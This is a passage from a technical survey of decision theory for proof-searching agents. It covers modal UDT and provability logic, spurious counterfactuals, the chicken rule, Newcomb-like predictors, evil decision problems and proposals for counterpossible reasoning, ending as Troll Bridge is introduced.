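Nesov proposed in 2012 to extend the chicken rule to the prediction. He observed that the predictor is too weak to act against the agent's forecasts of it, so the agent has to apply the rule on its behalf. As above, the predictor P fills the box only if it has proved that the agent returns 1. The agent runs S for M steps and returns 2 if it proves P()=1 in that time.

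If T is sound, P returns 1 only when A does. If S proved P()=1 within the M steps, A would return 2, P would have relied on a false theorem, and T would be unsound. So S does not prove P()=1 that early. Nesov hopes that S can still prove the conditional A()=1 → P()=1, which is what the agent needs. The agent would then control the prediction in Nesov's sense, since S could derive P()=1 only by assuming the agent's action.

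Wei Dai objected that if P does return 1, a trace of its run proves this. An agent that lists all proofs up to a sufficient length must find that trace, and no rule can prevent this. Nesov answered that M is very small compared with what the agent could compute, so the agent finds the conditional early, decides, and never reaches the trace. Nesov's proposal therefore includes deciding early and has the same difficulty.

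The rule also protects the prediction on one side only, because it doesn't prevent S from proving P()=2. If S proves this, the agent compares 0 with 1,000 and takes both boxes. Showing that the two programs reach the better result would require a proof that P finds its proof of A()=1, which Nesov lists as an open problem.

Wei Dai also asked how the agent knows which parts of the world to make unpredictable, a difficulty he thought might be fatal. Nothing in U identifies the predictor. Nesov replied that the agent should perhaps protect all sorts of facts in this way, as long as they remain predictable from its own action. He did not turn this into an algorithm, and it is hard to see how the agent could tell in advance which facts those are.

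### Is the problem unfair?

In the model in *What a reduction of "could" could look like*, utility depends only on the value that A returns. Drescher's problem breaks this condition. The program "return 1" gets 1,000,000, but a program that returns 1 after a calculation too long for P to follow gets nothing. On this view, the agent has not chosen badly, because no design can do well in every world where the payoff depends on how a program computes.

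One commenter on *Example decision theory problem* put the objection more formally. In the commenter's view, a world should take a strategy (a rule that assigns decisions to observations) and return an outcome, and a decision theory takes the world and the agent's preferences and returns a strategy. A predictor is part of the world, so it may examine the strategy but not the decision theory that produced it. Drescher's predictor examines the decision theory, so the commenter concluded that the problem is ill-posed.

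This correctly places the problem outside the original model, but that is a weak reason to dismiss the problem. Anyone who predicts a program from its source code sees how it chooses as well as what it chooses. The limited predictor problem breaks the same condition by rewarding speed, but an agent that accounts for its running time can still succeed in some cases.

Other worlds are more clearly unfair. A world could pay only agents that choose the alphabetically first option because it comes first. No utility maximizer can win there without giving up its method of choosing. Drescher's predictor, by contrast, rewards every program that it can prove takes only the uncertain box, whatever the program's reasons.

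Weakening the predictor further makes its demand less reasonable. One critic imagined an opponent in the Prisoner's Dilemma whose whole program is "return defect", with a note in the code saying that it defects only because it knows the other player will. The note doesn't affect what the program does, so no agent should care about it. A defender of the problem accepted that some predictors are too weak to matter. A predictor matters if its prediction would differ for agents that act differently, and P's prediction does differ for programs it can follow.

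A related game, which *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner’s Dilemma* quotes from Soares and Fallenstein, shows that a remedy can also lose money. Two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers total at most 10, each player receives that many dollars as they wrote, and otherwise both get nothing. A human who knows only that the other player is an excellent predictor writes 9, expecting it to predict this and write 1. A proof-searching agent that can derive the human's choice does write 1, because S proves that 1 yields a dollar and every other number yields nothing. If the agent were known to write 5 whatever it predicted, a human who reasoned this way would also write 5, and each would get $5. But against someone who writes 9 regardless, an agent that always writes 5 gets nothing.

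## What does provability logic show about the same agent?

Predicting a proof-searching agent's action requires working out which proofs exist, and people often make mistakes when they do this by hand. When the agent and its world are simple enough, provability logic (GL, after Gödel and Löb) replaces this work with a short calculation. A formula of GL contains only letters that stand for statements, the connectives of elementary logic, and the symbol □, read here as "provable in PA".

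GL proves a formula exactly when PA proves every arithmetical statement of that form, as *A primer on provability logic* explains. For example, GL proves □(□P → P) → □P, which expresses Löb's theorem for every P. A program can decide whether GL proves a given formula, though no program can do the same for PA. GL is easier to decide because it covers only general facts about provability and cannot express, for instance, whether a particular program halts.

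### From programs to formulas

Slepnev, in *Models of decision-making based on logical counterfactuals*, begins with an agent that someone offers chocolate. It says yes if it can prove that saying yes leads to chocolate, and otherwise says no. Let A be the statement "the agent says yes" and U the statement "the agent gets chocolate":

```
U ↔ A
A ↔ □(A → U)
```

The first line describes the world, in which the agent gets chocolate if and only if it says yes. The second line describes the agent, and U appears there only inside a box because A reasons about U but never runs it. A can appear outside a box in the description of the world, because a world program can run the agent.

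For an agent written as a program, the translation has four steps:

1. Write A as a program that asks a provability oracle about statements such as "A()=1 → U()=10".
2. Use the source codes to prove in PA that "A()=1" and "U()=10" satisfy a pair of equivalences like the two above.
3. Find a formula without letters that satisfies the same equivalences in GL.
4. Such solutions are unique, so PA proves that this formula is equivalent to "A()=1". If the formula is true, the program returns 1.

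With more than two actions or outcomes, each has its own letter, and exactly one action letter and one outcome letter are true. In Newcomb's problem, let A mean that the agent takes only the uncertain box and P that the predictor expects this. Slepnev writes the prediction as P ↔ A. The agent gets the 1,000,000 if and only if P is true, and the 1,000 if and only if A is false.

### Fixed points and levels

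In the chocolate problem, A depends on U and U depends on A. Circular definitions can have no solution, like "P ↔ not P", or too many, like "P ↔ P", which every statement satisfies. But if every letter on the right-hand side is inside a box, GL guarantees a solution, and any two solutions are provably equivalent. This solution is called a *fixed point*, and a program can compute it.

For the agents considered here, one can find the fixed point by filling in a table. Each row is a possible world in the sense of modal logic, which *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* compares to a row of a truth table. These worlds are called levels here, because "world" already means the program U. The levels are numbered from 0, and the one special rule is that □P is true at a level if P is true at every lower level. Level 0 has no lower levels, so every statement that begins with □ is true there,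 even □⊥, which means that PA proves a contradiction.

PA proves a statement if it is true at every level of the table. The statement is actually true if it is true from some level onward. "PA is consistent", or "not □⊥", is false at level 0 and true at every other level, so it is true but PA cannot prove it.

In the chocolate problem, □(A → U) is true at level 0, so A and U are true there too. A → U is therefore true at level 0, which makes □(A → U) true at level 1, and the same happens at every later level. The agent says yes, and PA proves that it does.

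Slepnev then reverses the offer, so that only an agent that says no gets chocolate. The first line becomes "U ↔ not A". At level 0, A is still true but U is now false, so "A → U" is false. □(A → U) is therefore false at all later levels, and so is A. The agent says no and gets the chocolate. PA cannot prove that the agent says no, because "not A" is false at level 0.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) had already used GL for programs that play against each other. FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will. When it plays a copy of itself, the equation for its cooperation is F ↔ □F. F is true at level 0 and therefore at every later level, so both copies cooperate.

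Against a program that always defects, the equation is F ↔ □⊥, so FairBot cooperates at level 0 and defects from level 1 onward. FairBot does in fact defect, but PA cannot prove this. Let PA+1 be PA with the added axiom that PA is consistent, PA+2 be PA+1 with the added axiom that PA+1 is consistent, and so on. PA+n proves a statement of the kind considered here if the statement is true at level n and all higher levels, so PA+1 proves that FairBot defects against the constant defector. Barasz and colleagues use this in the program PrudentBot, which cooperates if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it and PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against a constant defector. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but it defects against a program that cooperates with everyone.

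### Why the calculation ends

The table has infinitely many rows, but they eventually stop changing. Once a boxed statement (one that begins with □) is false at some level, it stays false at every later level, so its truth value changes at most once. When two successive levels agree on all boxed statements, every later level is the same. If the formulas contain k different boxed statements, there are at most k + 1 different rows. The last of them gives the agent's actual choice, so we can find that choice without searching through proofs.

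Deciding arbitrary formulas of GL can be much harder. The problem is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem solvable with memory polynomial in the size of the input. According to *The decision problem of provability logic with only one atom*, this is true even when formulas contain only one letter. The table avoids this difficulty because the equations determine the value of every letter.

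The same method can work for an infinite list of statements. *Fixed point theorem in the finite and infinite case* considers a list in which each statement is true if and only if the next one is provable. All the statements are true at level 0, so they are all true at level 1, and so on. Programs that put off cooperation in this way therefore all cooperate with each other.

Barasz and colleagues checked their results with a computer program based on GL. They believed they had proved one result on a whiteboard, but the program gave a different answer, and they found an error in their proof. Others later extended the program to the proof-searching agent.

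### Modal UDT

Slepnev's version of the agent for GL became known as *modal UDT*:

```
define A():
    for each outcome u, from best to worst:
        for each action a, in a fixed order:
            if PA proves "A()=a → U()=u":  return a
    return the first action
```

The last line is a default, so the agent takes the first action in worlds where the search finds nothing. Written as a formula, the rule is that the agent takes action a if the conditional from a to some outcome is provable and no action-outcome pair earlier in the search has a provable conditional. Unlike the oracle agent of 2011, modal UDT does not need a utility for every action, so it can act on one good result even if another action has no provable consequence.

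In the five-and-ten problem, let the agent check the action of taking the 5 before that of taking the 10. It looks for proofs of a utility of 10 first:

| Level | Is "taking the 5 yields 10" provable? | Is "taking the 10 yields 10" provable? | Action | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | yes | yes | take the 5 | 5 |
| 1 | no | yes | take the 10 | 10 |
| 2 and later | no | yes | take the 10 | 10 |

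At level 0, everything is provable, so the agent takes the action it checks first, which is the 5. "Taking the 5 yields 10" is therefore false at level 0 and unprovable at every higher level. At those higher levels, the agent goes on to the next conditional on its list, which is true at every level, and takes the 10.

The agent takes the 5 only at level 0, where PA is inconsistent. PA therefore proves "if the agent takes the 5, PA is inconsistent". This is harmless here because taking the 5 has utility 5 at every level.

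If the agent checks taking the 10 first, it takes the 10 at every level. PA then proves that the agent does not take the 5, and so proves the spurious conditional "taking the 5 yields 10". The agent returns before it would reach that conditional. Slepnev originally wrote that such conditionals are never provable for this agent, but accepted a reader's correction that they may be provable when the agent gets the best outcome anyway.

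### Why no separate chicken rule is needed

If PA proves that the agent does not take some action, then PA also proves that if the agent takes it, the best outcome follows. The agent searches for proofs of the best outcome before any other, so it finds a proof of this conditional during its first pass through the actions. It then takes that action immediately, unless an action earlier in the order also has a proof of the best outcome.

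Taking the refuted action would make PA unsound. So if PA is sound, the agent takes the earlier action. The conditional for that action and its premise are then both true, so the agent gets the best outcome. PA can therefore refute an action only when the refutation doesn't worsen the agent's outcome.

Benson-Tilsen found this effect in arithmetic when the search tests the highest value first. Slepnev later said that a separate chicken rule had turned out to be unnecessary.

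The method also covers choices between policies, including when the outcome depends on chance. In a problem that Slepnev adapts from the economists Piccione and Rubinstein, an absent-minded driver passes two identical intersections on the way home and must continue at the first and exit at the second. The driver cannot remember whether this is the first or second intersection, but sees a coin flip at each. A policy says what to do on heads and what to do on tails, so there are four policies. There are also four equally likely pairs of flips. The agent looks first for a policy that provably gets the driver home in all four cases, then in three, and so on. It finds that continuing on heads and exiting on tails succeeds in one case, when the first flip is heads and the second is tails. No policy does better, so the driver has a one-in-four chance of getting home.

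### The optimality theorem

In all these examples, the outcome depends only on the action, and GL can prove this. Such a problem is called *provably extensional*, meaning GL proves that if two agents facing the problem take the same action, they get the same outcome. This is stronger than Benson-Tilsen's condition that the world is behavioural, which requires only that the claim is true. A problem is provably extensional whenever its formulas mention the agent's action only outside boxes, as they do if the world runs the agent but does not depend on what anyone can prove about it.

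A theorem from November 2014 states that for every provably extensional problem, there is a true statement φ such that modal UDT gets the best outcome any agent can get in that problem if it searches for proofs in PA with φ as an extra axiom. The extra axiom requires no new logic, because PA with φ proves P exactly when PA proves φ → P. Each □P in the agent's description becomes □(φ → P).

The proof uses a table of the correct outcomes:

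1. For each action a, let f(a) be the outcome that a program which always takes a would get. Since the problem is extensional, every agent that takes a gets f(a). The best achievable outcome is therefore the best value of f.
2. Let φ say, for each action a, that the program which always takes a gets f(a). This is true by the definition of f.
3. From φ and "the agent takes a", PA can derive that the agent gets f(a), because GL proves the problem extensional. So all the correct conditionals are provable with the extra axiom, and the search stops at the best outcome in f or earlier.
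4. Suppose that it stopped at a conditional promising something better. The agent would take the action in question. Since the axioms are true, the conditional would be true as well, and the agent would get an outcome better than any agent can get. This is impossible.

Step 2 may seem to give away the answer, since φ lists what every action leads to. A later result reduces this worry by showing that for each problem there is some n such that modal UDT gets the best outcome by searching for proofs in PA+n, whose extra axioms concern only consistency. In the table, the truth value of φ eventually stops changing, and a large enough n excludes the levels before that point. The designer no longer has to know what the actions lead to, but still has to choose a large enough n.

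Eisenstat's world from the counterexample about proof length shows the difference that a stronger system makes. Action 1 yields 10 if PA is consistent and 0 otherwise, while action 2 yields 5:

| Level | Action, searching in PA | Utility | Action, searching in PA+1 | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 10 |
| 2 and later | 2 | 5 | 1 | 10 |

The world is provably extensional, because it mentions the action only outside boxes. The agent fails because PA is too weak, and adding one axiom to get PA+1 fixes this. With PA, the agent takes action 1 only at level 0, where PA is inconsistent, and so it proves that action 1 yields 0. With PA+1, the agent's proofs about action 1 no longer depend on what happens at level 0. Level 1 therefore has no relevant lower levels, so the agent again takes the first action on its list and gets 10. At every higher level, it has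 a correct proof that action 1 yields 10.

In a provably extensional problem, modal UDT does at least as well as any other decision procedure that GL can describe, provided that modal UDT's axioms are true and prove which action the other procedure takes and what outcome it gets. The axioms don't need to prove what the remaining actions lead to. Modal UDT's search either reaches the other procedure's action and outcome or stops earlier because it has found a proof of an outcome at least as good.

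### Evil decision problems

The theorem allows the axioms to depend on the problem. No single set of axioms works for all problems, as a forum member called drnickbone had argued informally before the argument was translated into GL. For any decision procedure T that GL can describe, one can define an "evil" problem in which the payoff depends on the action T would take in that same problem. An agent gets 5 for taking that action and 10 for taking any other.

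T cannot get more than 5, since it always does what T does. The definition refers to itself, but the required fixed point exists because T reasons about the world only inside boxes. The problem is also provably extensional, because T's action is a fixed part of the world and the action of the agent actually in the world appears only outside boxes.

When T is modal UDT with PA and there are two actions, T takes action 1 at level 0, action 2 at level 1, and action 1 from level 2 onward, so in reality it takes action 1 and gets 5. The program "return 2" gets 10. By the optimality theorem, modal UDT with strong enough axioms must also get 10 in this world, and PA+1 is enough. But modal UDT with PA+1 has its own evil problem, and so does every stronger version.

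One defence of modal UDT is that its rivals win through extra computation. A rival that wins by working out T's action and then doing something else has to reason further than T. The comparison result shows that T could do equally well if it learned what the rival does. The program "return 2" wins without reasoning, but whoever wrote it had to pick the right number.

Another defence is that modal UDT should be judged by what it would get if it took a different action, not by what a different program would get in its place. In the evil problem, a different action would not help, because the world would punish whichever action modal UDT took. PA proves that modal UDT gets 5 whatever it does. By this standard the agent has made no mistake, although a designer who could install a different program would still want to do so.

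### A world that is fair but not provably fair

The second standard does not excuse modal UDT in the world that pays nothing for taking the 10 if PA proves that the agent will not take it. The oracle agent takes the 5 there. In GL, with taking the 10 checked first, modal UDT does the same:

| Level | Does PA refute taking the 10? | Action | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | yes | take the 10 | 0 |
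| 1 and later | no | take the 5 | 5 |

The agent takes the 10 only at level 0. Because PA refutes everything at that level, including the action the agent takes, the agent gets 0. "Taking the 10 yields 0" is therefore true at every level, so PA proves it. The program that always takes the 10 still gets 10.

As with the oracle agent, PA proves exactly one utility for each action, and the one for taking the 10 is misleading. The table shows that this utility comes from a level at which PA is inconsistent. The agent treats what happens there as the consequence of its action.

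The condition of the theorem that fails is provable extensionality. The world is in fact fair, because when an agent takes the 10, a sound PA cannot refute that it does, and the agent gets 10. But GL cannot prove that equal actions always lead to equal outcomes. Compare a program that always takes the 10 with one that takes it only if PA is consistent. Both take the 10 at level 1, but the second does not take it at level 0. At level 1, PA therefore refutes taking the 10 for the second program but not for the first, so the second gets 0 and the first gets 10.

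A stronger proof system solves this problem. With PA+1, modal UDT takes the 10 at both level 0 and level 1. PA no longer refutes the action at level 1, so the world pays 10 there, and the agent goes on taking the 10. But this works only because the agent's system is stronger than the world's. If the world pays nothing when PA+1 refutes taking the 10, an agent that uses PA+1 takes the 5 again. The same failure occurs with every PA+n when the world's payoff depends on what the agent's own system refutes.

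### Predictors that look for proofs

Newcomb's problem is provably extensional if the predictor runs the agent, and modal UDT then takes only the uncertain box. Suppose instead that the predictor fills the box if and only if PA proves that the agent will take only that box. The world now mentions the action inside a box, and the theorem no longer applies. With taking only the uncertain box checked first, the table is:

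| Level | Action | Uncertain box | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | take only the uncertain box | full | 1,000,000 |
| 1 | take both | full | 1,001,000 |
| 2 | take both | empty | 1,000 |
| 3 | take only the uncertain box | empty | 0 |
| 4 and later | default | empty | 1,000 or 0 |

By level 4, each action has led to two different utilities at lower levels, so no conditional from an action to a utility is provable, and the agent takes its default action. Making the default "take only the uncertain box" does not help. The agent took both boxes at levels 1 and 2, so PA cannot prove that it takes only one, and the predictor leaves the uncertain box empty. The agent gives up the 1,000 and receives nothing. A program that always takes only the uncertain box gets 1,000,000.

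No decision procedure handles every case of this kind, though a different one might handle this case. In one world with actions 1 and 2, the outcome is good if PA proves that the agent takes action 1. In another world with the same actions, the outcome is good if PA proves that the agent takes action 2. For each world, some constant program succeeds. To succeed in both, a decision procedure would have to take action 1 at every level in the first world and action 2 at every level in the second. But at level 0 every boxed formula is true in both worlds, so a procedure that refers to its world only inside boxes takes the same action at level 0 in both and fails in at least one.

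*PA 100 cannot always predict modal UDT* considers an "escalating" version of the agent, which uses a stronger system in each successive proof search. Escalating does not restore the guarantee either. Even a predictor with a strong theory cannot always foresee what this agent does, and in worlds that contain such a predictor, a constant program can do better than the escalating agent.

### Worlds that do not fit the logic

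GL makes the agent's behaviour exact and computable by keeping only the logical relations between actions, outcomes and provability. Slepnev describes the version in GL as equivalent to an agent with a provability oracle, and agents with a proof limit as "almost" equivalent. This equivalence holds only if the world can be translated into modal formulas. If the outcome depends on a long numerical calculation, GL can represent the calculation's answer but not the steps needed to find it.

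Slepnev praised modal UDT as a local peak in the space of ideas, but said it went no further. He regarded it as a single-player theory and expected that two such agents reasoning about each other would not find enough conditionals to choose an action. More broadly, he thought the real world is more like a cellular automaton (a grid of cells that change step by step according to a local rule) than a modal formula, so decision theories need to work in that kind of world.

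## Can a different premise avoid spurious consequences?

A spurious conditional usually begins with a premise that S can refute. If the agent will not take action a, then "A()=a" is a *counterpossible*, a supposition that logic rules out. People can reason sensibly about some counterpossibles. *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) gives the example that internet encryption would fail if P equalled NP. That claim would still seem right if someone proved that P and NP differ, even though a refuted premise formally implies anything. Several proposals therefore keep the method of assuming an action and deriving the result, but change what the agent assumes.

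### Adding the action as an axiom

Adding "A()=a" to PA as an axiom and looking for a proof of "U()=u" changes almost nothing compared with looking for a proof of "A()=a → U()=u" in PA. By the deduction theorem, PA with the extra axiom P proves Q exactly when PA proves P → Q. To convert a proof of Q into a proof of P → Q, one writes "P →" in front of each line and adds a few lines to justify each step. A forum member suggested the extra axiom in the hope that refuted actions would no longer imply every utility. But if PA refutes A()=10, then PA with the axiom A()=10 is inconsistent and still proves every utility.

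The next suggestion was to test each enlarged theory for consistency and ignore the actions that fail the test. The answer was that the agent would then find spurious proofs of inconsistency. If PA can prove what the agent will do, only one of the enlarged theories is consistent, and which one it is depends on the agent's own test. Suppose that an agent with a provability oracle discards every action that S refutes, takes the best of the rest, and returns a default action if nothing remains:

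1. Let a be any action other than the default. If S refutes a, the agent discards a and does not take it.
2. S can prove this from the source code. By Löb's theorem, S therefore refutes a.
3. The same holds for every action except the default, so the agent takes the default, whatever the payoffs are.

The chicken rule uses the same test but responds in the opposite way, by taking the refuted action.

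A more radical version also removes the definition of A, so S treats A() as an undefined symbol with the assumed value. In the five-and-ten problem, S proves from A()=10 that U() is 10, and it cannot refute the assumption because it no longer contains a description of how the agent chooses. But removing the definition also removes the connection between the agent and its copies, so in Newcomb's problem with a separate predictor, S can no longer prove that the prediction changes with the choice.

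### Letting another program act

Benson-Tilsen's alternative was to ask what happens when some policy π takes action a. A later proposal makes this idea precise. The world program U takes an agent as input, and the agent evaluates an edited version of itself that returns the action under consideration and otherwise behaves as before. In the five-and-ten problem, the agent looks for proofs about what U returns when given the version edited to take the 10.

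The edited program returns its action without any search, so S can derive the utility directly from the text of U. The argument from Löb's theorem no longer applies, because the edited program's action doesn't depend on what S proves. Even the agent that takes the 10 by default, and that spurious proofs would otherwise lead to take the 5, now finds no proof that favours the 5.

One commenter agreed that this works but called it another form of causal decision theory, which might not solve the problems that proof-based agents were meant to solve, such as the absent-minded driver. The proposal's author described a failure in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose the opponent cooperates only if its own cooperation causes the other player to cooperate. A program that cooperates unconditionally does not meet this condition, so the opponent defects against it. The agent therefore expects 0 for cooperating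 and 1 for defecting, and it defects. The author accepted this result because they thought an agent should ignore the difference between reliably making a choice and having committed to it in advance.

### Cutting the agent out of a graph

A causal graph represents the world as a set of nodes, with arrows from causes to effects. Causal decision theory can use Judea Pearl's method of intervention, which cuts the arrows to the agent's action from its causes, then sets the action to the one being considered. The agent's source code is one of these causes, so knowledge of the code can no longer contradict the assumed action. Cutting the arrows also blocks the backward inference in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*.

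However, this method recommends defection in a Prisoner's Dilemma between identical programs, because the two players' actions are separate nodes. Soares and Fallenstein consider a *logical graph*, which adds a node for the algorithm A() with arrows to both actions. Setting this node changes both actions together, so cooperation gives the higher payoff.

Nobody knows how to construct such a graph in general. A detailed description of the world contains transistors, not a node labelled "the agent's action", and the agent may be running on several machines. If some actions need so much computation that the hardware might overheat, a graph with a single node for the action leaves out that risk. Constructing a logical graph also requires separating algorithms from the hardware that runs them and recognizing copies of an algorithm even when they look different.

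Finding every exact copy of the agent would still not be enough to build the correct graph. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an opponent that matches the agent's action 80% of the time and does the opposite otherwise. With the usual payoffs, cooperating yields 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 on average, and defecting yields 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4. But an agent whose graph links only exact copies to A() would treat this opponent as independent and defect. The correct graph links the opponent's action to both A() and a source of randomness. Other programs may be related to the agent without referring to it, or may rely on a rough model of it, and no one has a rule for how changing the agent's node should affect theirs.

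A proof-searching agent needs no graph because it can use S to derive the connections from the source codes. But S also includes facts about how the agent chooses, which can lead to spurious consequences. An intervention on a graph would remove those facts, though the graph includes only the connections that its designer has recognized.

### Proving a symbol with no meaning

Slepnev's example of a malicious proof supplier showed that valid arguments can lead an agent to choose any action. Nesov concluded in 2012 that the decision might as well take place inside the proof system. In his design, the agent responds to proofs about a new symbol B, which has no definition:

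```
define A():
    if S proves "B":      return 1
    if S proves "not B":  return 2
```

To give S a reason to prove one or the other, Nesov adds an axiom for every statement X and utility u:

If (□X → U()=u) and U() ≤ u, then X.

In words, if a proof of X would bring the highest possible utility, then X holds. Suppose action 1 yields 10, action 2 yields 5, and S can prove that U() is never above 10. If B is provable, the agent returns 1 and gets 10. The axiom for B therefore applies, so S proves B and the agent takes action 1.

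The agent now reasons from "B is provable" instead of "A()=1". A consistent S cannot refute this premise. An inconsistent system would prove B, so proving that B is unprovable would also prove that S is consistent, which a consistent S cannot prove about itself. A reader worried that Löb's theorem would still cause trouble, since the agent acts as soon as it finds a proof. But returning 1 does not make B true, so S cannot use the agent's response to prove "if B is provable, then B", and the reader withdrew the objection.

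The axioms themselves turned out to be contradictory. Another reader applied them to ⊥, a plain falsehood:

1. S proves U() ≤ 10, so the axiom for ⊥ becomes "if □⊥ → U()=10, then ⊥".
2. If ⊥ had no proof, □⊥ → U()=10 would be true because of its false premise, and ⊥ would follow.
3. But ⊥ is false, so S concludes that ⊥ has a proof. It has now proved its own inconsistency, and hence □X for every X.
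4. With □X given, the axiom for X becomes "if U()=u, then X".
5. S proves that U() is either 5 or 10, so X follows in both cases. S therefore proves everything.

Nesov conceded that the axioms do not work as stated. Limiting them to B and "not B" does not help in this example. Once S has proved B, it can also prove U()=10. Then "□(not B) → U()=10" holds because its conclusion does, so the second axiom applies and S also proves "not B". Nesov had noticed that one success triggers the other axioms in this way. He thought this might do little harm once the agent had secured the best utility, but it also makes the agent's action harder to predict.

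The same difficulty arises when two solutions are equally good. Suppose two copies of the agent, labelled 1 and 2, do well only if they choose different actions, and each responds to its own symbol, T1 or T2. Either "T1 and not T2" or "T2 and not T1" would produce the best result, but S cannot consistently prove both. The design also requires that there be a highest utility the agent can reach and that S can identify it.

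Readers suggested replacing each axiom with a rule of inference, because S could not apply a rule in reverse as it does an axiom in step 3. They also suggested using a logic in which a false premise alone does not make a conditional true. Neither suggestion led to a working system in that discussion.

### Looking for the whole function

*A simple approach to 5-and-10* begins with an agent that searches for a function f from actions to utilities such that S proves U() = f(A()). The agent stops at the first such function and takes the action with the highest value under f. In the five-and-ten problem, it may find the function with f(5) = 5 and f(10) = 0. It then takes the 5 and gets 5, so U() = f(A()) is true whatever the value of f(10). By Löb's theorem, S proves this equation as long as S can prove that the search would reach a proof of it before any proof for another function.

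In the post's repair, which came from a fellow student of its author, the agent finds every function that has a proof and gives each action the highest value that any of these functions assigns to it. The agent then takes the 10. It would take the 5 only if S had proved a function that assigns the 5 a value of at least 10, and U would then have to return at least 10 for the 5.

Because there are finitely many actions, proving U() = f(A()) means proving "A()=a → U()=f(a)" for every action a. The repaired agent is therefore very close to Slepnev's 2010 agent, which also relies on the highest utility that S proves for an action. The main differences are that the repaired agent searches proofs of every length and needs a utility for each action. Slepnev replied that the post was probably a reinvention of his earlier work.

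According to the post, nobody knows whether the problem returns if the agent stops at a maximum proof length. For the five-and-ten problem, the argument for taking the 10 still holds if the search is long enough to find the correct function. The post also claims that this agent can never prove what it will do, because it would have to prove that some function has no proof. This is slightly too strong, because if 10 is the highest possible utility and ties go to the 10, the agent takes the 10 even if S proves everything, so S can prove that the agent takes the 10.

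A related proposal replaces exact utilities with lower bounds, so the agent looks for proofs of "if A()=a, then U() is at least u". This would let the agent choose an action in the asymmetric Prisoner's Dilemma, where S may be unable to derive the opponent's choice, because S still proves that cooperating yields at least 0 and defecting at least 1. The agent defects if S proves no better bound for cooperating.

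### Treating the action as evidence

An agent can also follow evidential decision theory, assigning probabilities to statements and calculating an action's expected utility given that it takes that action. A refuted premise implies every statement about the action's utility, but a premise with probability 0 leaves the expected utility undefined, because the calculation divides by zero. Soares and Fallenstein point out that in a deterministic world, a sufficiently accurate description gives probability 0 to every action that the agent does not take.

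Some uncertainty about the action makes the calculation possible, but the result may still be a poor guide to choice. Soares and Fallenstein describe an agent that believes there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it 150 million. A researcher knows whether there is a scandal and can predict the agent perfectly. The researcher sends a message asking for 100 million in only two cases: there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or there is a scandal and the agent will refuse. The message explains these conditions. Given the message, paying is evidence that there is no scandal, so the agent compares losing 100 million with losing 150 million and pays.

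Paying does not prevent the scandal. An agent that always pays loses 100 million in 99.6% of cases and 150 million in the rest, an average of 100.2 million. An agent that always refuses loses 0.6 million on average. In the probabilistic form of UDT that Benson-Tilsen describes, the agent conditions on "my algorithm always follows policy π". If it uses the probabilities it had before the message, it compares these two averages and refuses. But it still cannot condition on a policy it is certain not to follow.

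One design avoids the division by zero by taking limits. In the five-and-ten problem, an agent that is certain it will take the 5 has no defined expectation for taking the 10. If it gave the 10 any positive probability, that expectation would be exactly 10. The design therefore considers beliefs that give every action a positive probability and takes the limit as they approach the agent's actual beliefs. The expectation for the 10 is still 10 in the limit, so the agent takes the 10 without ever acting at random.

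The method can fail when the agent decides in stages. Suppose the first stage can take 0 or pass control to the second, which chooses between 1/2 and 1. The agent may settle on passing control and then taking 1/2, because its second stage expects that if it chose 1, the first stage would have taken 0. The first stage never actually takes 0, but in the approximating beliefs it may be more likely to do so when the second stage chooses 1.

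### Deviating at random

Occasional random actions also keep the probability of every action above 0, and in the five-and-ten problem they give a correct estimate for taking the 10. A simple numerical example illustrates Slepnev's objection that Newcomb's problem contains two runs of the agent.

Suppose the agent normally takes both boxes, and each run independently deviates 1% of the time. The uncertain box is then full 1% of the time, whatever the agent chooses. The expected utility is 10,000 for taking only the uncertain box and 11,000 for taking both. For an agent that normally takes only the uncertain box, the estimates are 990,000 and 991,000, so taking both still looks better by 1,000. If both runs use the same random number, the estimates are 1,000,000 and 1,000, and the agent takes only the uncertain box.

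A predictor with the same beliefs as the agent causes a similar problem. Suppose the agent receives the bill it takes, plus 100 times the probability the predictor assigns to its taking the 5. Because the predictor cannot foresee random deviations, the agent finds that taking the 10 always pays 5 more, and in the long run it nearly always takes the 10. It ends up with about 10, when it could have had about 105.

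In the comments on *Decision Theory* (abramdemski and Garrabrant, 2018), the reader Gurkenglas proposed that the agent deviate from its choice with infinitesimal probability ε. The agent would look for a function that is linear in its probability of taking the 10. If it found a spurious proof that the 5 yields 5 and the 10 yields 0, it would take the 5 with probability 1 − ε and expect a utility of 5 − 5ε. The actual expected utility would be 5 + 5ε, so the spurious function would be false and Löb's theorem could not make it provable.

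Garrabrant objected that being uncertain is not enough, since the agent must actually deviate, and ordinary deviations could include irreversible actions such as shutting itself off. He also objected that if the agent has private random bits that affect nothing else, its designer has in effect supplied a causal counterfactual. Finally, utility may not be linear in the agent's probabilities. In his example, the agent picks heads or tails and wins if its pick matches that of a predictor, which knows the agent's probabilities but not its pick. The predictor picks heads if the agent's probability p of heads is below 1/2, and otherwise tails. The best value of p is 1/2. Extrapolating from small p, where the agent wins with probability p, could lead it to choose heads for certain, and it would then always lose because the predictor would pick tails.

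In his last example, the Löbian argument applies again because the agent has a twin. Both face the five-and-ten problem, and both get 0 if they act differently. Let p be the agent's probability of taking the 10. Since the two act alike, S proves that the utility is 5 + 5p. Suppose the agent ignores proofs about its own action but accepts proofs about its twin's, and takes the 5 whenever it finds two conflicting utility functions. If S also proved that the twin takes the 5, it would prove that the utility is 5 − 5p. The agent would then find two conflicting functions and take the 5, and so would its twin. By Löb's theorem, S does prove that the twin takes the 5.

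Gurkenglas answered that the twin has its own chance of deviating, so S cannot prove what the twin will do, or even that the two will act alike. They would act alike with probability 1 − 2ε + 2ε². This blocks Garrabrant's proof, but only if the randomness is built into every copy.

### The Troll Bridge problem

In *Troll Bridge*, crossing the bridge safely yields 10, staying off it yields 0, and being on it when the troll blows it up yields −10. A proof-searching agent has some excuse for refusing to cross, because its safety depends on PA being consistent, which the agent cannot prove. An agent that uses probabilities should be able to accept some risk, and with these payoffs crossing is worthwhile if the chance of an explosion is below one half.

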